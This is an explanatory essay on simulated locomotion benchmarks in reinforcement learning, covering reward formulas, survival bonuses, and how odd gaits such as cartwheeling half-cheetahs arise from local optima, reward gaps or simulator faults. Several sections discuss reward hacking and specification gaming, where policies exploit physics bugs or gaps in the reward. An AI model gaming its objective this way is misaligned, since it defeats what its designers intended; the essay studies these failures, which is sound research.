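# Whether locomotion benchmarks test optimizers or test controllers

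## Simulated locomotion tasks, and the difference between an optimizer and a controller

Simulated locomotion tasks are standard test problems in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Each task consists of a body with motorized joints in a physics simulator, such as Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant or Humanoid, and a rule that awards points mainly for moving forward. Since about 2016, researchers have used these tasks to compare training methods. They run several methods on the same body and consider the one that ends up with the most points the best.

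Some of the best-scoring bodies cartwheel, hop on one leg or exploit errors in the simulated physics instead of walking or running. Researchers disagree about whether such a result is evidence of a good training method or a flawed test, and the disagreement depends on details of how the tasks award points.

### One task in full: HalfCheetah

The usual versions of these tasks now come with Gymnasium, a software library that the Farama Foundation maintains. The paper *Gymnasium* (2024) presents the library's main feature as a common interface between environments and training algorithms. An environment consists of the simulated body, the physics and the reward. This interface lets a researcher connect any suitable algorithm to any body and compare the results.

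HalfCheetah, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, is a flat, two-dimensional figure with a torso, a head, one back leg and one front leg. It has six motors, at the thigh, shin and foot of each leg. At every step a program receives 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of the body's parts, and answers with six numbers between −1 and 1, the torques for the six motors. Those six numbers are the action. The simulator then advances by 0.05 seconds and hands back a reward:

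reward = v − 0.1 × ‖a‖²

Here v is the forward velocity over that step in metres per second, negative if the body moved backwards, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the six torques. The second term is the control cost, a small penalty for large torques. An episode is one run from start to finish. In HalfCheetah it always lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, whatever the body does. The benchmark's score is the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

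Each step lasts a twentieth of a second, so the half-cheetah earns 20 points for each metre between start and finish, minus the control cost. That cost is at most 0.6 per step, or 600 for the whole episode. A return of 5,000 therefore means that the half-cheetah covered between 250 and 280 metres, at an average of 5 to 5.6 metres per second. The formula has no term for feet, posture or which way up the torso is, so cartwheeling earns the same reward as running at the same speed and control cost.

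The policy, which engineers call a controller, is the rule that turns the 17 readings into six torques. It can be a large neural network, but it doesn't have to be. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, made each torque a weighted sum of the readings, so the whole policy for HalfCheetah is a table of 6 × 17 = 102 weights (plus, in some versions, a rescaling of the readings).

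Training is the search for good weights. Mania and colleagues write the problem as

maximize over θ: E[ r(π_θ, ξ) ]

where θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the policy with those weights, ξ for the chance element in an episode (the starting pose varies a little), r for the return, and E for the average over that chance element. The most basic form of their method starts with all weights at zero. It draws a random direction δ in which to change the weights, runs one episode with the weights nudged a small distance ν along δ and another with the weights nudged the opposite way, and compares the two returns. After doing this for N directions it moves the weights:

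θ_new = θ + (α/N) × Σ [ r(θ + νδ) − r(θ − νδ) ] δ

with α as the step size. Directions that raised the return pull the weights along, in proportion to how much they raised it. Then the procedure starts again from the new weights. In this basic form it learns nothing about an episode except its return, so it has no means of telling a run from a cartwheel that covers the same ground at the same control cost.

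The optimizer is the whole procedure that searches for a high return, including the choice of N, ν and α and any other tuning the researcher did. The controller is the 102 weights that remain when the search is over. After the search, a researcher needs to keep only the controller if the goal was a running half-cheetah, or only the optimizer if the goal was a better search method.

### The bonus for not falling

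A HalfCheetah episode continues if the robot lands on its back, whereas Hopper and Humanoid episodes end when the robot falls. Hopper and Humanoid also earn a fixed bonus for every step on which they have not fallen. The table gives the default constants for version 5 of the tasks, from the HalfCheetah page and the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* and *Humanoid* pages.

| Task | Reward per step | Episode ends early if | Full episode | Return for standing still |
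|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | v − 0.1‖a‖² | never | 1,000 steps, 50 s | about 0 |
| Hopper | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | torso drops to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11°) | 1,000 steps, 8 s | about 1,000 |
| Humanoid | 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost | torso height leaves the range 1.0 to 2.0 m | 1,000 steps, 15 s | about 5,000 |

Hopper is a one-legged figure with three motors. Its episode also ends if the magnitude of any angle or velocity exceeds 100. Humanoid is a three-dimensional figure with two legs, two arms and 17 motors, and its contact cost penalizes large contact forces.

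The last column matters most for Humanoid, where researchers have often treated a return of 6,000 as success. The bonus alone supplies 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 of that, or 83 percent, to any body that keeps its torso at the right height for 15 seconds. The other 1,000 points require an average forward speed of 0.8 metres per second, a slow walk that covers 12 metres. If the motors run at full torque throughout, the control cost subtracts 272 points and raises the required speed to about 1 metre per second, ignoring the contact cost. The bonus matters less on Hopper. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800, and a hopper that survives the full episode must average about 2.8 metres per second to reach it.

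Mania and colleagues noticed the problem with Humanoid when they were choosing a reward threshold. Earlier papers had counted the episodes a method needed to reach 2,500, or 5,280. A body that stands still for half an episode reaches the first figure, and one that stands until the end and then topples forward gets more than 5,000. Mania and colleagues did not consider these thresholds "meaningful for locomotion" and chose 6,000, which Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI had used before them. The bonus also interfered with training. Their method kept finding policies that stood still for a thousand steps, so they subtracted the bonus during the search and restored it for the final scoring. That adjustment is part of the optimizer in the sense used here, although nothing in the finished controller shows that it was needed.

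These calculations depend on the version of the task. Humanoid-v1, which Mania and colleagues used, has the same bonus of 5 as the current version 5, so the 83 percent applies to their threshold too. Other details have changed. A bug in version 4 set the contact cost to zero, and the Farama Foundation warns that Humanoid results from before and after a change to the model partway through the library's history are not comparable. A rival suite from 2016 gave its humanoids a bonus of only 0.2 per step and used half the current control cost for HalfCheetah. A score of 6,000 on Humanoid is therefore hard to interpret unless the version is given.

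### Where the tasks came from

Two of these three bodies started out in research on control, where nobody was comparing learning algorithms. Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Periodic Tasks with Contacts*, made a simulated one-legged robot hop by predictive control. In this technique the program plans a short stretch of movement, carries out only the first action, and plans afresh from wherever the body has ended up. Their planner minimized a cost:

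cost = 10 × (speed − 1)² + 0.1 × (height − 1)² + 0.01 × ‖u‖²

where u is the vector of motor commands. The task was to travel at 1 metre per second with the centre of mass about 1 metre up, and going too fast cost as much as going too slow. To judge the result, Erez and colleagues threw the hopper to the ground and watched whether it got up and resumed its gait, which it did. They then lengthened its top segment from 50 to 80 centimetres while the planner went on using the old measurements, and it still hopped. Both are tests of a controller. They ask what the body does when something goes wrong, and a total of points from undisturbed episodes would not have answered that.

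The humanoid followed in 2012, in *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization*. Tassa, Erez and Todorov wanted a simulated human figure to get up off the floor from any pose and recover from large disturbances, not to run. They designed their cost for the body's state to be small when the figure stood still, and one of its four terms penalized horizontal velocity. Planning of this kind has to simulate many possible futures for each moment of real movement, so they needed a very fast physics engine and built MuJoCo, which Gymnasium's locomotion tasks still use.

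Separating the optimizer from the controller makes little sense in predictive control, because the search runs while the body moves and produces every action. The distinction applies to learning, where the search comes first and produces a finished policy. HalfCheetah comes from learning research, and the Farama Foundation traces it to a paper by Paweł Wawrzyński on a cat-like robot that learns to run.

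The learning benchmarks arrived in 2016. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) argued that the field could not measure its progress on continuous control because it had no common and challenging test. They assembled 31 tasks, including a hopper, a half-cheetah and two humanoids, and gave all the locomotion bodies the same goal of moving forward as quickly as possible. This is the suite with the 0.2 bonus. OpenAI's Gym, released the same year, had its own versions of the tasks, which Gymnasium continues. The 2016 benchmarks replaced the target speed of 1 metre per second with an open-ended reward for speed. They also dropped the humanoid's penalty for moving forwards, though Duan and colleagues kept a small one for moving sideways. The open-ended reward suits a benchmark because it leaves room to rank methods that have all learned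 to move, whereas a target speed caps their scores.

### One score, two readings

Duan and colleagues scored each training method by its average return over all training episodes, across five runs with different random seeds. On their HalfCheetah task, a method called DDPG averaged 2,149 and another called TRPO averaged 1,914, while random actions averaged −91. The DDPG and TRPO averages combine the poor early episodes with the better later ones, so they describe the training process rather than any single policy.

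Other papers report the return of the trained policy. Mania and colleagues averaged the return over 100 episodes not used in training, and their best Humanoid policies scored above 11,500. Taken literally, this figure measures a controller. But such figures usually appear in a table with one column per training method, as evidence about which method is best, so they are also used to measure the optimizer. Counting the episodes needed to reach a threshold return combines the two measurements. On HalfCheetah-v1, one version of random search needed about 1,700 episodes to reach a return of 3,430, and TRPO needed 4,250. The count describes the search, and using the threshold means assuming that a policy with that return has learned the task.

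In a 2018 blog post from his series *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the random-search paper, used the same results to compare optimizers and to assess controllers. He wrote that random search, with a few small changes, did better than every other method on these tasks and was much faster. He then turned to the controllers, showing four Humanoid gaits with returns above 6,000, none of which looked "particularly realistic" to him, and a top scorer at 11,600 whose gait he thought might not work in reality.

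*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) distinguishes benchmarks from domain-specific test environments. Its example of a test environment is a simulator of one particular robot, for which an engineer needs a control algorithm. The engineer checks how far the simulator departs from the real robot, tunes a learning algorithm until it yields a good controller, and runs that controller on the robot. The engineer wants the policy itself, whereas a researcher using a benchmark trains a policy only to find out whether the method for obtaining policies performs well on the chosen metric. The paper points out that someone who tests a method on Atari games does not necessarily care about an agent that plays Atari well.

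On this account, HalfCheetah and its relatives are benchmarks because nobody needs a working half-cheetah. Voelcker and colleagues add the requirement that an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives, and they checked this with different versions of Hopper. Which objectives count as similar is open to dispute, because the objective could be to maximize a coded reward, whatever it contains, or to get a body to move properly. Each reading has its defenders.

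On the optimizer view, a locomotion benchmark compares how well methods maximize an objective defined by the reward function, simulator, episode length and termination rule, exactly as coded. The way the body moves is not a separate criterion for judging a method.

On the controller view, the benchmark should compare methods by how well their policies move a body. A high return from a gait that no observer would accept as sound walking, running or hopping is a sign that the score doesn't measure what it should.

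## Four kinds of strange gait, and which of them show strong optimization

The optimizer view and the controller view differ on how to judge odd gaits that earn a high return. Many odd gaits don't earn a high return, and those count against the training method on either view.

A degenerate gait earns substantial return, but observers would not accept it as sound. It may arise because the search stopped at a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve although better policies exist. It may also arise because the reward omits something the designers cared about or the simulator gets the physics wrong. A degenerate gait that earns more than the intended gait because of either flaw is an exploit gait. Some gaits only look degenerate and are an unusual but sound way for that body to move.

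The table shows how to tell these cases apart. The stated objective is the task exactly as coded, and the intended task is what the designers or users wanted the body to do, such as run forward on its feet.

| Kind of gait | Does it earn more than the best ordinary gait? | Does it survive a smaller time step or another physics engine? | Does the stated objective exclude it? | What it suggests about the search |
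|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimum | No | Usually | Sometimes | Weak, at least on that run |
| Gap in the reward | Yes | Yes | No, but the intended task does | Strong, unless the gait was easy to find |
| Fault in the simulator | Yes | No | No, but the intended task does | Strong, unless the gait was easy to find |
| Odd but sound | About as much, or more | Yes | No, and neither does the intended task | Strong |

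### Gaits that a better search would leave

Most of the evidence on odd humanoid gaits comes from random search. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, the conference version of their study, made three changes to the basic update of their weight tables. The full method rescales each sensor reading by its running mean and spread, it can discard all but the b most promising of the N random directions, and it divides each step by σ, the standard deviation of the returns just collected:

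θ_new = θ + (α / bσ) × Σ [ r(θ + νδ) − r(θ − νδ) ] δ

The division by σ matters on Humanoid because a small change to a high-scoring policy's weights can make the humanoid fall early, so policies with similar weights get very different returns. Without the division, the steps would eventually have been a thousand times larger than at the start of training.

Mania and colleagues tuned the settings on three random seeds, the numbers that determine the randomness in a run, then trained with those settings on 100 new seeds per task. On every task except Walker2d, about 70 percent of the runs produced successful policies. On Walker2d, which uses a two-legged figure that moves in two dimensions, the rate was 20 percent. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirl.

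These gaits turned up on the seeds where training was slower. Mania and colleagues say a run may fall short because it needs more iterations or because it has settled in a local optimum. They treat the odd gaits as local optima, and a one-legged hop could plausibly be one. Putting the other foot down now and then would probably trip the body, so policies close to the hop would all earn less reward, even if a two-legged running gait with very different weights would earn more. A stalled run looks the same as a slow one until the slow one improves, so some of these humanoids might have got further with more training. In either case, the same search did better on other seeds with the same body, reward and settings, so the hopping and swirling humanoids are evidence of weak search.

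The study's best Humanoid return, 11,600, was the maximum over all the settings tried during tuning and the three fixed seeds. It came from the odd gait that Recht doubted would work in reality. With the current version's bonus and speed weight, a return that high requires an average speed of about 5.3 metres per second, ignoring penalties. That is a running speed, and more than six times the speed required for a return of 6,000.

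Mania and colleagues found no higher Humanoid return in the literature, so no ordinary gait was known to beat this one. Its oddness is therefore not a sign of a weak search. It is less clear which of the other three kinds this gait belongs to. Recht suspected the physics, because MuJoCo smooths contact forces to run fast, but this was only a suspicion. In this one study, odd gaits appear both where the search did badly and where it did best, so a gait's appearance is weak evidence of how good the search was.

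The same question arises with a well-known half-cheetah that learned to move forward lying on its back. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes it and guesses at how this happened. During random movements, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward every time. From there, a single burst of force produced a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once the half-cheetah was reliably landing on its back, pushing itself along in that position was easier to learn than getting up and running.

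Irpan uses the case to argue that poor local optima are much more common than reward hacking, by which he means a clever solution that earns more reward than the intended one. He was giving a practitioner's impression and didn't count cases, but an experiment in *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) later supported his reading of the half-cheetah.

They trained half-cheetahs with DDPG, took the best policy, and recorded the smallest and largest value of each state variable during its runs. They then trained new policies with an emergency stop, which ended the episode with no further reward whenever a state variable left its recorded range. They repeated the experiment with 48 seeds. Without the stop, many policies ended up flipping the half-cheetah over and scooting. With it, training was faster and the policies consistently earned more reward.

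The emergency stop only takes options away. A policy that stays within the bounds earns exactly the same return in the ordinary task, so the better gaits had been available to the runs that ended on their backs. This is about as direct a demonstration of a local optimum as one could ask for, and it suggests a general way to run the return test: forbid the strange gait during training, then compare the two results under the original reward. If the restricted search wins, the strange gait was a failure of search. (If it loses, the matter stays open, because the restricted search may itself have got stuck.)

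In *GEP-PG* (2018), a study of exploration methods, half-cheetahs that ran too fast were liable to fall, so return dropped suddenly close to the optimum. Small changes to a very fast run can therefore sharply reduce return, and a cautious search may end with a slower gait.

### Gaps in the reward

The usual reward doesn't depend on posture, so a half-cheetah can score points while moving on its back. To count as an exploit gait, though, moving that way would have to score higher than running. The cartwheeling half-cheetah is a better candidate.

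A clear case of a reward gap predates the benchmarks. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, selecting both their bodies and their controllers for average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep their speed. The physics was correct, since a falling tower does pick up speed, but the score did not require the creatures to propel themselves. Sims closed the gap by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

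The towers also show that an exploit gait doesn't always require strong optimization. The collection explains that a tall body that falls is simpler to find than limbs that walk. A search that stops at the tower scores well on the stated objective, but finding the tower may take less optimization than finding walking. To use an exploit gait as evidence of a strong optimizer, one would want to know how many other methods missed it.

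Designers can also make a strange gait unprofitable. For its half-cheetah experiments, *FlowOpt Policy* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models, used the following cost, which the planner tries to make small:

cost per step = −v + 5 × max(0, −0.3 − h)² + 3φ² + a small charge for motor effort

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second, h is the torso's height relative to its resting height in metres, and φ is its pitch angle in radians. A half-cheetah on its back has a pitch of π, so the pitch term alone subtracts 3 × π², or about 30 points. It would have to move about 30 metres per second faster than an upright one to get the same reward. Standing still on its feet would get it a higher reward than moving on its back at any plausible speed. A method that produced an upside-down gait under this objective would have failed to optimize, whereas under the usual reward we would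 have to compare returns to judge the same gait.

Termination rules can exclude gaits as well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed the rule that ends a humanoid's episode once its torso drops too low. They wanted a wide variety of gaits, sorted by the share of time each foot touches the ground, and had assumed that a share of zero was impossible. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the floor.

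Dharna and colleagues put this among cases where a policy exploits bugs in a physics engine, but they describe no bug; a rule in the stated objective had changed. The example also doesn't establish that hip-gliding earns more reward than walking, because the search was for variety as well as return. It does show that much of an ordinary-looking gait can depend on a single rule about torso height.

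If a reward has gaps, a better optimizer might find more of them and produce stranger gaits. Two recent robotics studies give conflicting evidence on this. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with two methods and the same reward. PPO, an established method, produced a natural walk. FastTD3, which trains faster than PPO on such tasks, produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unfit for a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but PPO then walked too slowly to be useful. Seo and colleagues suspect that researchers had tuned the original reward for PPO. If so, the tuning had corrected the faults that appeared in PPO's gaits but not others that could appear with a different method.

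*Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) reports the opposite result. TD3 and SAC, two methods that reuse old experience, both reached higher returns than PPO and produced more athletic running. PPO converged to a less dynamic gait with shorter strides. Better optimization improves the gait when the reward tracks good running closely enough, but may make it worse when the reward does not.

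### Faults in the simulated physics

A simulator computes motion in small time steps, and a foot can sink into the floor between them. At the next time step, the engine detects the overlap and pushes the foot out. If the push is too strong, it gives the body energy that a real body would not gain.

Soft robots in one evolution experiment moved this way. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The *Digital Evolution* collection reports that the creatures shrank to a handful of cells, sank into the ground between steps, and vibrated across the floor as the simulator pushed them back out. Sims's swimming creatures exploited a related fault by twitching small body parts so fast that the accumulated integration errors propelled them. He concluded that any bug that leaks energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". Tassa, Doron and colleagues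 (2018) quote this as "Sims' Law" in *DeepMind Control Suite*. They ran several learning methods on every task in their benchmark and revised the tasks until the physics seemed stable and impossible to exploit.

The corresponding test is to rerun the same policy with a shorter physics step. The policy must keep acting at its original intervals, or the test changes the controller as well as the physics. In the *FlowOpt Policy* half-cheetah, for instance, the planner acts every 0.05 seconds, and the simulator could cover that time in ten steps of 0.005 seconds instead of the current two steps of 0.025. If a gait depends on the corrective pushes, its speed should fall sharply.

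Running the policy in a different physics model is a harsher check, and roboticists already use it before they risk hardware. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) tested its final humanoid walking policies in a separate MuJoCo environment with different dynamics, contact models and motor responses. Versions of the method without some of its components stepped irregularly there. But a gait can fail in the second model without having exploited a flaw in the first, because the gait may just be fragile or the second model may be wrong.

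*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) has a good safeguard against a faulty second model. Before using a hand-built physics model to judge new policies for a four-legged robot, the study checked that a policy already known to walk also walked there. That policy had two feet on the ground 79 percent of the time, against 84 percent in the recorded data. Without this check, it would have meant little that many of the new policies, trained inside learned simulators, fell over or stood still. To rule out mere fragility, one could also train a new policy in the more accurate physics. If the gait comes back with a similar return, it did not depend on a fault in the original simulator.

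One popular example remains unproven by this standard. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The paper takes the case from a 2019 video by Code Bullet and presents it as exploiting a simulator bug. That is plausible, since a real robot's legs would jam or scrape. But a body can also slide on a slippery floor under accurate physics, and then the gap would be in the reward. A run with a shorter time step and realistic friction would show which explanation is right. A comparison with the best walking policy would show whether the slide was an exploit gait at all.

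### Odd gaits that are sound

Hopping and walking backwards indicated a poor search on Humanoid, but they don't always. In a competition to control a simulated person with a prosthetic leg, one team's training ended in two gaits with similar average scores. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), which collects the competitors' solutions, calls them the Dancer and the Jumper. The Dancer turned round during its first few steps, then walked backwards. The Jumper hopped on the healthy leg and used the prosthetic one for balance. The Dancer scored slightly better, which the team attributed to walking backwards being a more efficient way to handle changes in the target velocity. The task didn't specify which way to face, so if the team is right, walking backwards was a good solution.

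A gait may also look strange because earlier rewards made a different gait familiar. Learned controllers for four-legged robots usually trot. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) traces this to rewards for holding a set velocity, which favour moving the body at a nearly constant speed. When the robot was rewarded for reaching a position instead, it developed an asymmetric gait in three phases, with larger and smoother steps.

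Judging whether a gait is sound requires a view of the intended task, and experts disagree about the same robot. A six-legged robot in a 2015 study by Cully and colleagues flipped over and walked on its elbows. The search was for the fastest gait at every combination of foot contact, including no contact at all. The *Digital Evolution* collection lists the elbow walk among unexpected but valid solutions because it met the search criteria. *AI Finds A Way* groups it with the hip-gliding humanoid and calls both exploits. Measuring speed or contact forces would not settle the disagreement. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

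Designers can reduce the problem by saying in advance which gaits they will accept. For the Control Suite's humanoid, Tassa and colleagues list running backwards or sideways among the possible solutions, and regard the variety as useful for studying local optima. Running backwards is therefore acceptable on this task, and whether the method that produced it optimized well depends only on how its return compares with the best available.

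### A case nobody has sorted yet

These distinctions are still hard to apply to new work. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues, 2026) taught simulated humanoids to play tag. Two Unitree G1 robots, each with 29 motors, share an arena, and one chases the other. When they come within half a metre of each other, the chaser gains 5 points and the other robot loses 5. A robot that falls or leaves the arena loses 10. A single policy learns both roles by playing against a changing league of 32 earlier copies of itself. The reward has no term for natural movement.

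The robots learned to lunge, dodge and dive, and often moved in unusual ways. Hogg and colleagues write that some of these motions may be effective exploits of the simulator's contact model and others poor play, and that they have not yet determined which are which. Exploits are plausible because players in an earlier hide-and-seek game built in MuJoCo learned to push ramps through the arena walls. Poor play is also plausible because the tag results come from a single training seed, and without a second run for comparison, it is unclear whether this one got stuck.

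The return test is hard to apply to a game because a player's score depends on the opponent. Hogg and colleagues measured playing strength with Elo ratings, but only against the policy's own earlier versions. A clumsy lunge could keep winning if every opponent in the league shared the same weakness. The physics test would be easier. The simulator computes 200 steps per second and the policy acts 50 times per second, so one could replay the matches with finer physics steps and check whether the players that move oddly still win. Hogg and colleagues propose penalizing unnatural motion in future work. Penalties might well remove the odd movements, but they would not show whether those movements had been exploits or mistakes.

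## The half-cheetah that learned to cartwheel

In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) took an existing training method and let a program choose its hyperparameters, the settings researchers usually pick by hand. Some of the tuned half-cheetahs cartwheeled instead of running and received several times as much reward. A few went so fast that the simulator failed.

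### How PETS learns and plans

The method was PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). PETS is model-based, meaning that it learns to predict how the body will move and plans with those predictions. With the default settings for HalfCheetah, it works as follows:

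1. The half-cheetah moves at random for one episode, and the program records each state, the action taken there and the state that followed.
2. Five neural networks train on this record, each on its own random resample of it. Given a state and an action, a network predicts the change in the state, as an average and a spread. The five tend to disagree about movements that are rare in the record.
3. At every step of the next episode, the planner draws 500 sequences of 30 actions, enough for 1.5 seconds of movement. It uses the networks to predict 20 possible outcomes of each sequence.
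4. The planner keeps the 50 sequences with the best predicted reward and draws 500 new ones that resemble them. It does five such rounds.
5. The half-cheetah carries out only the first action of the resulting plan, and the planner starts again from the new state.
6. After the episode, the program adds the new movements to the record and retrains the networks.

The planner scores a sequence of actions by its average predicted reward:

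score(a₁, …, a₃₀) = (1/20) × Σ_p Σ_t r(s_t^p, a_t)

The letter p indexes the 20 predicted outcomes, s_t^p is the predicted state at step t of outcome p, and r is the task's reward formula. The planner scores 2,500 sequences in total for every 0.05 seconds of movement.

PETS uses predictive control with learned physics, so it never produces a finished policy. Its planner can plan a cartwheel only if the networks predict cartwheels well, and the networks learn from movements the body has already made.

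### Tuning by copying the best runs

Zhang and colleagues divided the settings into two groups. Three control how the networks train: the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The other five control the planner, including how far ahead it looks and how many sequences it draws. They tuned one group at a time and left the other at the values Chua and colleagues had picked by hand.

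One of their tuning methods was population-based training, which comes from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017). Forty runs of PETS train side by side, each with its own settings. After every five episodes, the program ranks the runs by their average return over the last three episodes. It then replaces the worst eight runs with copies of runs from the best eight, including their networks and settings. In three quarters of the copies, it changes the settings slightly, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2. In the rest, it draws new settings at random. A run's settings can therefore change many times during training, and the sequence of changes is its schedule.

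A variant with backtracking also stores the best runs from all earlier stages and periodically replaces poor current runs with stored ones.

The other two methods kept the settings fixed during each run. Random search tried 40 random combinations and trained each one for the full 300 episodes. Hyperband started many combinations on short runs of 33 episodes and continued only the most promising. Each search used about 12,000 episodes, or nearly a week of simulated movement.

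### Running at 10 metres per second, rolling at 50

When Zhang and colleagues tuned the planner's settings, most runs under random search or backtracking ended with a return of about 10,000. Plain population-based training did better because a few of its runs learned to roll.

The differences were much larger when they tuned the networks' training. Most of the fixed settings that random search and Hyperband tried produced no useful movement and a return near zero, while the top five runs under population-based training reached returns of about 50,000.

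The table below converts these returns into speeds, given that the reward is 20 points per metre minus a control cost of at most 600. For comparison, it includes the registered reward threshold for HalfCheetah-v5, which is 4,800 according to Minari's dataset page *simple v0*.

| Result | Return | Distance in 50 s | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered threshold | 4,800 | 240–270 m | 4.8–5.4 m/s |
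| Most runs with tuned planner settings, under random search or backtracking | about 10,000 | 500–530 m | 10–10.6 m/s |
| Top five population-based runs with tuned network training | about 50,000 | 2,500–2,530 m | 50–50.6 m/s |

An Olympic 100-metre sprinter averages about ten metres per second. Fifty metres per second is 180 kilometres per hour. The higher figure is the average of the best five of 40 runs, so it doesn't represent a typical result.

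Other tuning methods also achieved high returns. When Zhang and colleagues tuned all eight settings together and doubled the budget, random search and Hyperband both beat population-based training on the half-cheetah this time, and the simulation broke again. They suspect that population-based training works poorly with so many settings at once.

### Why backtracking kept the half-cheetah running

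A half-cheetah that stumbles earns less for a while than one that keeps running. Backtracking replaced such runs with better stored ones, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why tuning the planner with backtracking didn't lead to rolling. In their blog post on the experiment, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that stumbling and flipping over can turn into a cartwheel, and that repeated cartwheels build up much more speed than running.

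The way PETS works makes this plausible. If the half-cheetah never falls during a run, PETS collects no data on what it can do upside down, so its networks are unlikely to predict a roll correctly. The planner must also look far enough ahead, because a fall reduces speed immediately and the roll makes up for it later. Zhang and colleagues trained 40 half-cheetahs that differed only in the planning horizon. Those with a short horizon did well for the first ten episodes but never learned the higher-reward gaits. The shortest horizon allowed was five steps, or a quarter of a second, which may be too short to include the later gain in speed.

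Plain population-based training also discards weak runs, but it compares each run only with others at the same stage. A run whose half-cheetah stumbles continues if it stays out of the bottom fifth. If the half-cheetah then learns to roll, training replaces other runs with copies of that run.

Backtracking can't be the whole explanation. Random search never replaces a run, yet most of its runs with tuned planner settings also ended near 10,000. Runs seem to have rarely discovered rolling even when nothing interrupted a stumble, and population-based training had the advantage that it could copy the discovery. Most falls probably didn't lead to a better way of moving. In the experiment on planning horizons, the worst half-cheetahs kept falling and learned nothing better.

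Discarding runs that fall was therefore a sensible rule for getting a half-cheetah to run, and under backtracking the whole population reliably learned to run fast. But running was only a local optimum for return. An observer would have preferred the search that produced 40 good runners, even though it optimized the stated objective less well.

The problem also occurs outside cartwheels. Jaderberg and colleagues described population-based training as "inherently greedy", since it favours whatever is doing best at the moment. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the learning rate as an example. Good hand-made schedules often keep the rate high for much of training, and population-based training can produce worse networks than they do. Backtracking makes the selection even greedier.

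### The schedules did not work a second time

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the best schedules could be reused by applying them to fresh runs of PETS with five random seeds. On the half-cheetah, the schedules from both population-based methods did worse than the fixed settings from random search and Hyperband. Zhang and colleagues concluded that schedules don't transfer even between runs on the same task, and recommend fixed settings to anyone who needs a reusable configuration.

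Most of the tuned settings still beat the hand-picked ones in fresh runs, and the improvement on HalfCheetah was about tenfold. Some of these runs also overflowed the simulator.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the schedules failed because the fresh runs started from different initial networks, but another of their results suggests that missing data could be a cause. In their main experiments, a run that copied another also received that run's recorded movements. When they left this record out, the top-five return fell by 25 percent with tuned planner settings and by 75 percent with tuned network training. A 75 percent drop from 50,000 leaves 12,500, which is not far above the return of the ordinary runners. A fresh run also starts without the record of successful rolls that the original runs inherited, and the schedule alone may not make up for that.

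The return of 50,000 therefore came from PETS combined with one particular search, including all its copying. Chua and colleagues had recommended PETS because it needed little data, using 125 times fewer samples than PPO on the half-cheetah. The tuning search used 40 times as many episodes as a single run. On the optimizer view, the search is legitimate if a rival method gets the same budget.

### A permitted roll and an impossible speed

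The task as coded permits a cartwheel, and the half-cheetah's flat body makes one easier because it can't fall sideways. A three-dimensional body would have to keep its balance through every turn.

Other researchers have excluded the roll on purpose. *GPU-Accelerated Continuous-Time Successive Convexification for Contact-Implicit Legged Locomotion* (2026) uses a half-cheetah planner that discards any candidate movement in which the torso tilts past a critical angle or drops too low, so it can't choose a cartwheel whatever the reward. The pitch penalty in *FlowOpt Policy* would also make rolling a losing strategy. If the pitch angle accumulates across turns, a half-cheetah that has rolled over once loses 3 × (2π)², or about 118 points, at every step, and the loss grows with each further turn.

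The overflow is a numerical fault. Motors with limited torque can add only a limited amount of speed each second, so in exact physics no gait could reach infinite speed within 50 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overflow to a bug, and they stopped plotting a method's results once a third of its runs had failed this way. Lambert and colleagues reproduce a typical MuJoCo warning of an invalid or huge acceleration after 40.42 seconds, at about step 808 of 1,000.

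The overflow itself earns no reward. In the experiment, the affected runs stopped. The current engine resets the simulation when a value becomes invalid or too large, according to MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation. A reset would put the half-cheetah back at its starting point and cancel the points for the distance it had covered.

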